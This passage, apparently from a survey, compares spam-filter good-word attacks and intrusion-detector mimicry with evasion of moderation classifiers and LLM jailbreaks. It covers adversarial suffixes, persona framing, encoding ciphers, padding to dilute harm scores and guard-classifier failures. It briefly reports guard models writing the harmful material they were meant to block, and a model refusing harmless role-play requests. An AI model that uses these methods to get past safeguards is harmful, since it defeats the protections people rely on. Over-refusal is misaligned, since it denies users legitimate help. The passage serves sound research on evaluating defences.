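These two figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because each is the best of four lists and a spammer without feedback would not know which list to use. The Reuters list worked very well on naive Bayes, but the attacker needed 735 Reuters words for the maximum-entropy filter. The Usenet list was the worst of the four against naive Bayes, at 257 words. Lowd and Meek also extrapolated the passive figures from the weight of a typical word on each list, without sending padded messages through the filters, which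 is how the Usenet figure can exceed the 250 words on that list. But even a poor choice of list got half the blocked spam past naive Bayes with fewer than 300 words, about the length of a page.

Lowd and Meek's active attacks start by finding a message that the filter only just blocks. To find one, the attacker changes a legitimate message into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. Adding a single innocent word is then usually enough to get the message delivered, so the attacker can try words from a dictionary, one per test message, and keep those that work. The quick version of the attack stops once it has found enough good words. A slower version also ranks them by strength, using spam-like words to offset them, without the attacker knowing how much weight the filter gives any word.

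Lowd and Meek ran each version 100 times against each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words.

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Never enough | Never enough | None |
| Frequent English words, best list | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words rarer in spam than in English, best list | 112 | 149 | None |
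| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Getting from 20 words down to nine, the length of a short sentence, took the attacker about 65,000 extra test messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek reckoned that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million spam messages past a filter. If the filter protected only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many. All the users in their experiment shared one filter, which suits a spammer best because one word list then works on everybody. Wittel and Wu had made the same point about filters that serve a whole organisation. If every user had a separate filter, the spammer would have to learn each one's habits.

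As the first step in a test of retraining, Lowd and Meek also padded real messages with words chosen at random from a list of 1,000 that the active attack had found. They stopped when the message got through or after adding 100 words. The quick list reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63%, and the ranked list reduced it by 87%. Either list reduced the amount that the maximum-entropy filter blocked by more than 99%.

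### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

Without an attack, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes while blocking the same share of legitimate mail. But it performed much worse than naive Bayes under an active attack.

The way each filter sets its weights explains this. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately, while maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together so that the total score sorts the training messages as well as possible. Maximum entropy can therefore rely heavily on a few words that separate spam from legitimate mail especially well. This makes it more accurate when senders choose their words without considering the filter, but it also lets a spammer who finds those few words disguise spam very efficiently.

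In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the most innocent word in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of −0.13, so it would take eight words of that strength to get the median spam message past the filter. The strongest weight in the maximum-entropy filter was −0.63, and two such words would be enough. The average innocent word, however, had almost the same weight in both filters, about −0.02.

Which filter was easier to evade depended on whether the spammer could send test messages. A spammer who had to guess mostly chose words with an average effect, and with the best word lists needed 149 words against the maximum-entropy filter and 112 against the other. A spammer who could send test messages found the exceptionally effective words, which made the maximum-entropy filter the easier one to evade.

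Lowd and Meek tried to make the maximum-entropy filter harder to fool by retraining it with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to make it more robust but less accurate on ordinary mail. A developer who compares filters only on ordinary mail would therefore choose the maximum-entropy filter without seeing that it is more vulnerable to attack.

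This was one comparison between two filters that both add up word weights. It does not establish that accurate filters are always fragile.

### Padding against language models

Researchers have also tried padding on newer spam filters, which do more than add up words. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT, to recognise spam in two public collections of e-mail. They attacked a simpler filter to find good words, 11 for one collection and 23 for the other, then added these to spam at different points in the message. Because language models respond to word order, Tang and Li also tried putting the words into complete sentences.

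The position of the added text mattered far more than its grammar. When the words or sentences came at the beginning of the message, both models missed all of the spam. When they came after the first sentence, the models missed between 27% and 53% of it. Additions at the end had little effect. On the larger collection, the models missed at most about 5% of the spam with padding at the end, compared with 1% to 4% with no padding.

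In Tang and Li's interpretation, a language model reads later text in light of what came before, so innocent words at the start affect how it interprets everything after them. A simpler explanation is possible, because they had set the models to read only 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message. Padding at the start would have taken up most or all of those tokens and pushed the advertisement past the limit, while padding at the end of a long message would itself have fallen past the limit. If so, the filters failed because they never read the spam, and a model that reads the whole message might do much better. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

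The experiment also gave the attacker unusually good information. The good words appeared only in each collection's legitimate mail, and several from the larger collection, which came from the energy company Enron, were names that an outsider would be unlikely to guess. Still, the attacker found the words by attacking a different kind of filter, and they worked on the language models without any test messages being sent to those models. A spammer with a sample of a company's mail may therefore not need access to its filter.

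Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) noted in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* that most earlier studies had used a single collection of mail and older types of filter. They tested six neural-network filters on three collections, and attacked them mainly by altering words already in the messages. On the Enron mail, deleting the words that most influenced one filter cut its accuracy from 98.6% to 65.4%. Replacing those words with a blank marker cut it to 55.4%, while replacing them with synonyms cut it only to 96.3%.

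This weakness is less severe than it looks, because a spammer could seldom use the damaging changes. The words that mark a message as spam are often the ones that sell the product, so deleting them may delete the payload. Substituting synonyms is closer to what a spammer could do, but the researchers could not find a synonym for every word and so changed less of the text. Hotoğlu and colleagues also altered legitimate messages along with the spam, so a drop in overall accuracy does not measure how much spam got through. Lowd and Meek's attacks left every word of the original advertisement in place, and in that respect their older experiment is better evidence about evasion.

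### A break-in disguised as file transfers

Wagner and Soto faced a harder problem than the spammers, because an intrusion detector that records the order of system calls keeps no running total that an attacker could lower. A single unfamiliar sequence of calls counts against the intruder, no matter how many familiar ones surround it.

They wanted a detector whose code they could study, and the only one they found to download was pH, which Anil Somayaji and Stephanie Forrest had built on the six-call design. pH alerts the administrator and slows down any program that behaves strangely. The delay doubles with every unfamiliar run among the program's last 128 calls, so ten unfamiliar runs make the next call wait 1,024 units of time. An intruder who causes many unfamiliar runs practically stops the program.

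Wagner and Soto installed pH on a Linux machine and disconnected it from the network so that no real attack could contaminate the results. They trained the detector on a file server program as it handled hundreds of large downloads over two days. Then they chose, more or less at random, an existing attack script that exploited a flaw in the file server to give the intruder an interactive shell, a command line from which to control the whole machine. They confirmed that pH detected the script in its original form.

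Next they searched for a disguised version of the script. The script made 15 system calls once it had control of the server. Nine of these repeated the same step and could be merged into one, which left seven. The search program could insert any number of harmless calls between them, and it looked for a sequence made entirely of runs that pH had recorded during training.

There was none, because no chain of recorded runs led to three of the seven calls. One of the three created a directory, and another started a new program. The server had only sent files for two days, so it had presumably never needed to do either.

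Wagner and Soto then changed the attack by hand. The intruder did not need to create a directory, since an existing one would work. The other two calls were needed only to open the interactive shell, so Wagner and Soto gave up the shell. They reasoned that an intruder might be just as happy to add a new administrator account to the machine's password file and log in with it later. This version needed eight calls, all of which the search could reach, and the search found a sequence that raised no alarm. The work took a few hours, with the search program already written.

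The detector ruled out the original attack in every form that the search covered, so the intruder had to use a different payload, one that created a secret administrator account. But such an account is about as useful to an intruder as a shell, so this restriction gave the machine's owner little protection. Blocking one version of an attack helps only to the extent that the attacker's next-best option is less useful to them.

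### Padding with calls that do nothing

The disguised sequence contained more than 130 system calls, but only eight carried out the attack. The rest were what Wagner and Soto call "semantic no-ops", calls that have no effect on the attack. Many system calls, such as one that gets the time, already fit this description. The detector ignored whether calls failed, so the intruder could also use others by making them fail on purpose, for instance by trying to open a file that does not exist.

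An intruder uses no-ops as a spammer uses good words, to surround the payload with material that the filter or detector associates with normal use and that doesn't change the payload's effect. But the intruder has to place them more carefully. A good word lowers a naive Bayes score by the same amount anywhere in the message, so a spammer can paste a list of them at the bottom, whereas a no-op helps only if it and the calls just before and after it form a sequence that the detector has recorded. The intruder in the experiment needed about 16 no-ops for each working call and could not have arranged them without knowing the recorded sequences.

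On the other hand, padding is less of a drawback for an intruder than for a spammer once it is in place. The recipient of a padded advertisement may notice the odd words and delete it, but an operating system will carry out 130 calls just as it would eight, including the pointless ones.

No-ops can still reveal an attack, because system calls that an intruder makes fail on purpose often have strange arguments. Inoue and Somayaji report that a later detector that examined arguments caught the attack Wagner and Soto had constructed.

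Wagner and Soto's attack fits neither of Lowd and Meek's categories because they assumed that the intruder knows the detector's database. The intruder does all the searching beforehand on a copy, without sending test messages to the target or having to guess. They defended the assumption by arguing that the same program on the same operating system behaves in much the same way everywhere. An intruder could record the program's behaviour on several similar machines and use only the runs common to all of them. This is plausible for standard software, but they did not test it, and they listed differences between databases as a possible barrier to a real attack.

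### A stricter detector and its false alarms

Wagner and Soto tested the disguised attack by feeding its sequence of system calls to stide, a separate program that compares system calls with a database of recorded runs. Stide reported no mismatches. The researchers did not build the attack into a working script or run it on a machine that pH was protecting.

*Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2007) explains that stide and pH store the same observations differently. Stide stores whole sequences of system calls and accepts only exact matches. For each call, pH keeps separate lists of the calls that have come one place earlier, two places earlier and so on. It accepts a sequence if every earlier call is on the right list, even if those calls never occurred together. Stide is therefore the stricter check. A sequence that satisfies it should also satisfy pH, so the intruder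 had not needed pH's extra tolerance.

Inoue and Somayaji trained both methods on records from an internet name server, which translates web addresses into numbers. With runs of six calls, the whole-run method accepted 958 different runs, and the method used in pH accepted about 9.4 million. The looser method raised only 3 false alarms in twelve days of ordinary use, compared with 106 for the whole-run method, so an administrator would much prefer it. But it also gives an intruder thousands of times as many runs to hide an attack in.

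Recording longer runs is one way to restrict the intruder again. With runs of ten calls, the looser method raised 11 false alarms in the same twelve days and the stricter one 400. Inoue and Somayaji found this encouraging for the looser method, but they pointed out that no length stops every mimicry attack. An intruder whose calls reproduce a complete stretch of normal activity will pass with any of these settings.

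Wagner and Soto's training data probably made the search harder than it would be on a real server. They trained the detector on two days of downloads, which gave it a narrow record of normal behaviour. A server that also accepted uploads and created directories would have given the intruder more runs to use. However, they did not report how many false alarms this narrowly trained detector would have raised in everyday use, so we cannot tell whether anyone would have kept it running.

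### From a checked sequence to a working attack

An intrusion could still fail even if the detector would accept its sequence. The intruder must first take control of the program without raising an alarm, and must also get the whole long sequence into it. Wagner and Soto did not estimate how many security flaws allow both. They tested one script on one program, with one detector and one configuration of one operating system, and wrote that this was enough to show that a risk existed but not how large it was.

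According to Inoue and Somayaji's 2007 paper, Kymie Tan and colleagues had published a full implementation of a mimicry attack on stide shortly before Wagner and Soto's work appeared. *Automated discovery of mimicry attacks* (Giffin, Jha and Miller, 2006) used a program for the part that Wagner and Soto had done by hand. The analyst describes the unsafe condition that the intruder wants to bring about, instead of listing the calls that an attack needs, and the program searches for any permitted sequence that leads to it. It can switch from one way of doing harm to another without a person suggesting it. Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson (2008), in *A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors*, still described long mimicry sequences as difficult to find, and proposed a different method that they considered more practical.

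Intruders also try to evade detectors that look at much more than the order of system calls. Many current systems build a provenance graph, a map of which programs on a machine have started other programs, opened files or made network connections. Intruders pad their attacks with harmless activity to make the surrounding part of the graph look normal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detectors, cites a study in which these mimicry attacks evaded every graph-based detector the researchers tested, without changing what the attack did.

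*ProvAgent* (2026) reports a better result for a new detector, which learns what each kind of program normally does and how much its behaviour may vary. The test used published attack code that had defeated several earlier systems to add harmless activity to the records of an attack, and detection remained stable. Added activity that is unusual for the program performing it makes the detector more likely to raise an alarm. The test covered one set of records, and the attack code predated ProvAgent. An intruder who knew how the detector worked would presumably add activity that was normal for each program, and the test did not include such an attack.

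## Experiments on moderation classifiers and model refusals

By 2017, researchers were trying spammers' tricks on software used to moderate online comments. That year Google and Jigsaw, another Alphabet company, launched Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. Its developers had collected millions of comments, asked panels of ten people to rate them from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and trained a model on the ratings. The New York Times planned to use the scores to pick out abusive comments for its human moderators.

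### Misspelt insults

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine toxic sample phrases from Perspective's website and slightly misspelt the insulting words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces. The phrases' toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%, although a person could still read every insult.

Without access to the model, the researchers typed variants into the public web page and watched the score. Spammers send test messages in much the same way, but a score gives more information than a yes or no. An alteration that hid a word from the model in one phrase usually hid it in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of altered words and reuse it.

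Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless phrases. When Hosseini and colleagues inserted "not" so that the phrases no longer insulted anyone, the scores fell only to between 65% and 84%. Hiding the offensive words had lowered the scores much more, which suggests that the scores depended mainly on whether certain words were present.

Nine hand-altered phrases show that the weakness existed but not how common it was. The researchers also noticed that Perspective was fairly robust to random changes in toxic words, so an attacker needed some trial and error.

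### One friendly word

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier research, which had been trained on Wikipedia comments or tweets, and tried six automated attacks on each. Two attacks changed spellings, two added or removed spaces, and two appended 10 to 50 harmless words. The researchers measured the results with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and combines the share of hateful messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

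Appending harmless words is the same technique as the good-word attack, and it worked on most of the detectors. One neural network's score fell from 0.70 to 0.27 when the added words were common in English, and to 0.15 when they were typical of the harmless messages in its training data. A simpler detector that reads short runs of characters fell from 0.75 to 0.48 with common words and to 0.47 with the better-chosen ones. The least affected detector, which fell from 0.50 to 0.45, was trained on tweets that were mostly offensive but not hateful. Ordinary words are not typical of those tweets, so adding them did not help the attacker much.

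Gröndahl and colleagues also gave a reason padding works on this kind of task. Adding friendly words to a hateful message does not make it harmless, even though adding a slur to a harmless message makes it hateful. A detector that weighs signs of hate against signs of harmlessness treats both kinds of word the same way, so friendly words can offset hateful ones. Spam filters have the same weakness.

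Their most damaging attack removed all the spaces from a message and added a single positive word. Word-based detectors have a fixed vocabulary and treat everything outside it as the same unknown item. Without spaces, the hateful message became one unknown item, and the positive word was the only one the detector recognised. All five word-based detectors fell to 0.01 or less. The two character-based detectors fell only to 0.52 and 0.55, because most of the character sequences they relied on remained. People can read text without spaces, with some effort.

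The researchers then retested Perspective on the nine phrases from 2017. Google had since updated it, and the phrases with the old alterations now scored between 0.38 and 0.94. The new attack brought all nine below 0.40, the threshold below which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic. The update had therefore made the published alterations less effective but had not removed the underlying weakness. Perspective also still produced false alarms, and adding a swear word to a compliment raised the compliment's score from 0.03 to 0.82.

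### Moderation classifiers since 2025

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) cites a report that Perspective, which is now being retired, handled 500 million requests a day. In one of the last tests of the service, *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), it labelled all nine of Hosseini's toxic sentences correctly, but the researchers still had to build an add-on to handle negation.

Some platforms still use filters that people can evade by altering the text of a message. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the filter that the streaming service Twitch offers for its chat channels. The study took 50 offensive fragments that AutoMod always blocked and used a language model to alter them in six ways. AutoMod blocked 42% of the fragments when they were respelled to sound the same, 22% with added spaces, 20% with added punctuation, 4% with symbols in place of some letters, and none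 with the letters reversed. However, it caught a few very common slurs in every form except the reversed one.

AutoMod's errors on unaltered text had the same cause. It caught only 22% of the hateful messages in the audit's main test, and about 90% of the ones it missed contained no swear words. When the researchers replaced the targeted group's name with a slur in 110 missed messages, AutoMod blocked all of them. It also blocked at least 89% of a set of educational or friendly sentences that contained sensitive terms, although Twitch's rules allow such uses. Attackers therefore have little need to disguise hateful messages, because most of those without slurs get through unaltered.

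*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested the current version of OpenAI's moderation classifier and its predecessor on the same attack samples and found the current version more robust. But the least effective attack in the comparison, which changes individual characters, still succeeded 71% of the time. This figure probably overstates the danger, because some of the altered messages no longer clearly attacked a protected group, so the classifier may have been right to pass them.

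Small changes to a text can bring the accuracy of some neural toxicity classifiers close to zero, even though these networks do not simply add up words. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked inside several such classifiers to find out why. In one of them, switching off a single internal component restored up to 70 percentage points of the lost accuracy and hardly affected performance on ordinary text. This weakness resembles that of the maximum-entropy spam filter, which was accurate but easy to fool because it relied heavily on a few words. On another collection of text, however, the weakness was spread across many components.

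Platforms are increasingly replacing dedicated classifiers with general language models that apply a written policy (Chance and Chang, *Policy Over Purpose*, 2026). *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that familiar substitutions of symbols for letters did not hinder detection by language models, which have seen them many times. Less familiar disguises still have some effect. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 models on harmful and harmless messages containing Chinese characters with altered shapes. The share of harmful messages that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the false-alarm rate rose by 4.7.

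Moderation models do much worse when the attacker can keep revising a message. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) tested repeated rewriting in the style of human users and counted only rewrites that stayed readable. Leading language models let through 80% of the harmful messages on average. Smaller models, including versions trained on a real platform's moderation decisions, let through 91%. These figures are not comparable with the 6.1-point rise for Chinese characters, because that test used fixed disguises. Lowd and Meek found a similar difference between spammers who could test messages against the filter and those who had to guess.

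Other disguises work because people see how text looks, while classifiers process it as a string of symbols. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), researchers placed visually prominent harmful phrases among harmless words. With the most noticeable styles, 90% to 94% of participants reported seeing the harmful phrase, while commercial moderation services could miss it. The disguise resembles a mimicry attack, which also evades a detector while keeping its harmful effect.

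Language models do not reliably account for context either. Chance and Chang tested four general models and four moderation systems on reclaimed slurs, which the targeted communities sometimes use with pride. None of the eight reliably matched community members' judgments of which uses were hateful, and the moderation systems had no clear advantage. This was a harder version of the test Perspective failed in 2017, when it could not distinguish an insult from its denial.

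### Diluting a harm score

The spam results did not show how far harmless text can dilute harmful text when a filter does more than add up words. Two experiments from 2026 help to answer this. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tests a detector for AI systems that read and act on people's e-mail, though this detector still adds up weights. Padding an attack with random harmless e-mails did not help it evade the detector, but repeating the words with the most strongly harmless weights did, whether they came before or after the attack. An attacker would have to know or discover those weights, as in the spam experiments.

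*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and averages a harm score over the whole prompt. When the researchers appended two harmless sentences to a harmful request, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. The success rate rose to 19% with four sentences and 90% with eight.

This looks like a good-word attack, but an average behaves differently from a sum. Suppose the harmful request scores $h$ and the attacker adds $n$ harmless sentences of about the same length, each with a negative score $b$. The two kinds of total are

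$$S_{\text{sum}} = h + nb \qquad\qquad S_{\text{average}} = \frac{h + nb}{n+1}$$

The sum falls without limit as $n$ grows, so enough padding will defeat any threshold, but the average never falls below $b$. In the experiment, padding lowered the average score of harmful requests from 7.86 to about −3.8, but ordinary harmless prompts scored about −24. The detector had failed because its threshold was too high. After the researchers lowered it to a level that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the detector caught every padded request they tried, with up to 256 added sentences. They acknowledged that an attacker might still get through with padding written to score far lower than ordinary text.

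### Two reasons why refusals fail

Chatbots usually refuse requests without computing a separate score that padding could dilute. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text in a likely way, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation. The second cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns from a large and varied body of text, but its safety training covers a much smaller range, so it can understand some requests that are unlike anything it has learned to refuse.

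Wei and colleagues tested about 30 kinds of prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety tests. They marked each answer by hand as a refusal, on-topic or unclear, but didn't check whether the on-topic answers were accurate. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests when asked plainly. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. On a separate set of 317 requests, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

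Wei and colleagues designed some of the tests to check the proposed causes. One attack required the answer to begin agreeably, which makes a refusal less likely to follow. GPT-4 answered 22% of these requests, but only 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeable opening. Another attack set rules against the usual phrases of a refusal. It succeeded on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. These results fit the idea of competing objectives, though with 32 requests the differences amount to five and eight answers. The researchers could not inspect the models' training, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis.

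Mismatched generalization has a clear counterpart in spam filtering. Early filters missed "Vi@gra", which recipients could read because their knowledge of spelling was much broader than the filters' training. The intrusion detector that ignored the arguments of system calls had a similar gap. In those cases the gap was between a filter and a separate reader, whereas in a model that refuses requests it is between the model's own capabilities and its safety training.

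The problem of competing objectives has no real counterpart in spam filtering. A spam filter does not write replies or follow instructions. Its owner has to balance stopping spam against delivering legitimate mail, but does so in advance by choosing a threshold, which a message cannot change. A chatbot has to balance its objectives in every conversation, and the attacker writes part of the text that determines the result.

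The best-known kinds of jailbreak each resemble an older attack, up to a point.

| Jailbreak family | Nearest older attack | What they share | Where the likeness ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Good words added to spam | Added text leaves the payload as it was | The suffix changes what the model is likely to write next |
| Persona framing | Mimicry of normal program behaviour | Harm sits inside a pattern that looks legitimate | The frame changes what the request seems to be for |
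| Obfuscation | Misspelt spam | The filter reads the disguised text poorly | The model under attack must decode it |

### Adversarial suffixes and good words

Like the words at the bottom of a spam message, an adversarial suffix is an addition that leaves the original text alone. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found such suffixes by automated search. Their method looked for text that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request, since a model that has started to agree usually continues. If the agreeing opening consists of the words $t_1, \dots, t_k$, the search tries to raise

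$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(t_i \mid \text{request, suffix, } t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This is a sum, like a spam filter's score, but its terms are for the words of the answer, and each term depends on all the text before that word. A naive Bayes filter gives each word in the message a fixed weight, so a spammer can collect good words one at a time. A word in a jailbreak suffix has no weight of its own, which is why suffixes tend to look like gibberish and people cannot write them from a list.

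Unlike a good-word attack, the search can also lose the payload. Zou and colleagues noted that if they had rewarded only an agreeable first word, they might have found text that made the model drop the harmful request and agree to something else. They therefore aimed for a reply that began by repeating the request.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" first tested attacks on open models, whose inner workings anyone can examine. A single suffix, found with 25 harmful requests, worked on 98 of 100 new requests to a small model called Vicuna and on 84 of 100 to Meta's Llama 2. The paper then tested suffixes found on open models against commercial chatbots, whose inner workings are not public. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that each chatbot tried to fulfil when given at least one of several suffixes.

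| Commercial model (2023) | Request alone | With suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

Spammers had used the same shortcut, taking good words from one source and trying them on a filter they could not inspect. The shortcut works to the extent that the two systems have learned similar things. Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. When the search ran too long, the suffixes fit the open models more closely but worked less well on other models.

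Adding more text did not always help, either. Joining three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47% to 80%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29% to 24%. GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer text and replied with a clarifying question. A chatbot has to process the padding along with the request, whereas a mail program delivers a padded advertisement whether or not the padding makes sense.

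Those models are now outdated, and a separate detector can often recognise such suffixes. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a guard classifier that judges each prompt by its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. In a test, it caught all 60 requests with suffixes, apparently because the embeddings still reflected the harmful meaning despite the added noise. The test did not include suffixes designed to fool Reflex-Guard, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who adapts.

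### Persona framing and mimicry

Persona framing wraps a request in a role, a story or a claimed purpose. As in a mimicry attack, the harmful part is placed inside a pattern that the defence associates with legitimate use. Galinkin and Sablotny noted that jailbreaks and harmless prompts have a quite similar overall mix of words, so a filter that only counted words would have little basis for telling them apart.

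But the harmless system calls in a mimicry attack do not change what the harmful ones do, and a detector that examines the calls' arguments can detect this. A frame, however, changes how a reader understands a request. People may ask about poisons in identical words because they treat patients, write novels or want to kill someone, and the text cannot establish whether a stated purpose is true. A guard that examines the request more closely may therefore find no further evidence, whereas a better intrusion detector usually has more to examine.

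In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, the most effective role-play prompt worked on 97% of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4. It never worked on Claude v1.3, and neither did the purest role-play prompts from the same public collection. Evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained that model specifically to refuse harmful role play. As a side effect, Claude also refused a harmless request when it came in the same role-play frame. The training did not protect against other methods, and every harmful request got through in at least one form.

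Guard classifiers now face the same difficulty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guards. Depending on the topic, the guards let through 8% to 24% of requests from a standard public collection, most of which ask outright for something harmful. They let through 74% of the requests framed as research and 87% of those framed as business.

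Qwen3Guard, the guard with the best overall score, classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts written for the study. Young suggests that the guard may have learned from the public prompts during training. But the new prompts were also harder, so the gap doesn't show how much of the drop was due to novelty and how much to framing. The samples were small, with 28 business requests and 47 research requests, and the study's team wrote them in styles they expected to get past the guards. Some of the examples are questions an honest security manager might ask, so a guard that let them through was not clearly wrong, and blocking them would inconvenience many professionals.

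Two of the guards also stopped classifying and behaved like chatbots in 11% and 14% of their responses, which no spam filter could do. Sometimes they wrote the harmful material they were supposed to block. Developers had built both guards from models trained to be helpful, and Young suspects that this earlier training caused the behavior. If so, competing objectives can affect a guard classifier as well as the model it protects.

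### Obfuscation and misspelt spam

Obfuscation rewrites a request in a form that safeguards handle poorly, such as altered spelling, a cipher or another language. Human readers decoded misspelt spam, but the model must be able to decode an obfuscated jailbreak prompt.

Wei and colleagues put their 32 requests into a common encoding that represents data as plain text. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it did not understand the question. GPT-4 also struggled with a simple letter-substitution cipher, answering 16% of the requests and giving unclear replies to 62%.

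The weaker model was therefore safer against encoded requests, although it was the most vulnerable to role play. Spam filtering had no equivalent, since human recipients did not get better at reading disguised text from year to year. Wei and colleagues expected later models to understand more ciphers, which would give attackers more disguises unless safety training kept up.

The attack closest to misspelt spam, in which numbers and symbols replace similar-looking letters, was among the least successful. It worked on 9% of the requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude. These substitutions are so common that safety training probably covers them, or the models may read the words as if they were spelt normally. This agrees with the recent finding that such substitutions no longer hinder moderation by language models. An attacker gains most from a disguise that the model can read but that rarely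 appeared in the harmful requests it was trained on.

From these results Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A guard cannot recognise a harmful request in a message it cannot decode. Recent tests of guard classifiers largely support this. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on encoded harmful requests and on the reasoning and answers that other models produced in response. None could reliably tell safe from unsafe material. Two versions of Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of zero on the reasoning, so they correctly flagged no unsafe examples.

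A guard with limited ability to read disguised text can sometimes compensate by decoding it first. Reflex-Guard decodes one common encoding before it classifies a prompt, and it caught all 100 encoded requests in its test. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend converting unusual characters and formatting to a standard form as one of several measures. This approach works for encodings the developer has anticipated, but a fixed list of decoders is unlikely to be complete, because GPT-4 and Claude could suggest disguises that they could interpret in the 2023 experiments.

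A guard may also be able to block a message without understanding it. In the *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* experiments, language models sometimes detected toxic text whose meaning they failed to reconstruct. A guard may therefore not always need parity, provided that few harmless users write in ways that look equally strange.

### Strong against one family, weak against another

A defence can do very well against one of these families of attack and badly against another. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, tested 11 language models as filters against several kinds of attack. Averaged over the models, the share of harmful requests that passed ranged from almost none to about 75%, depending on the kind of attack. A single success rate for "jailbreaks" is therefore of little use without a list of the attacks it covers.

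In Reflex-Guard, the guard that caught every suffix and every encoded request caught none of 60 requests that had been broken up and restructured. The paper reports that the guard caught all 60 with the threshold lowered from 0.25 to 0.03. But it also reports that most of these requests scored between 0.019 and 0.023, below even the lower threshold, so it is unclear how much the change helped.

Attackers can also combine techniques from different families. Wei and colleagues combined the agreeable opening, the ban on refusals and the encoding. Each had worked on at most 34% of the requests to GPT-4 when used alone. Together they worked on 56%, and a version with further restrictions on the answer worked on 94%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested newer combinations on the theory that a model can learn to resist each technique and still fail when several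 are used at once, because safety training seldom covers combinations.

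## Measurements of what disguise costs the attacker

Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a successful jailbreak, accurate or not. Later studies measured how much disguising a request lowers the quality of the answer.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. The usual measure counted any non-refusal as a jailbreak, even when the model agreed to help and then wrote nonsense.

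Souly and colleagues built an automated judge, StrongREJECT, to correct this. A language model decides whether a reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the judge computes

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.75. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both counts.

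To test the StrongREJECT judge, five people rated 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT overestimated the human ratings by 0.01 on average, while a simple search for refusal phrases overestimated them by 0.48. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it scored as stronger tended to be the ones people rated weaker.

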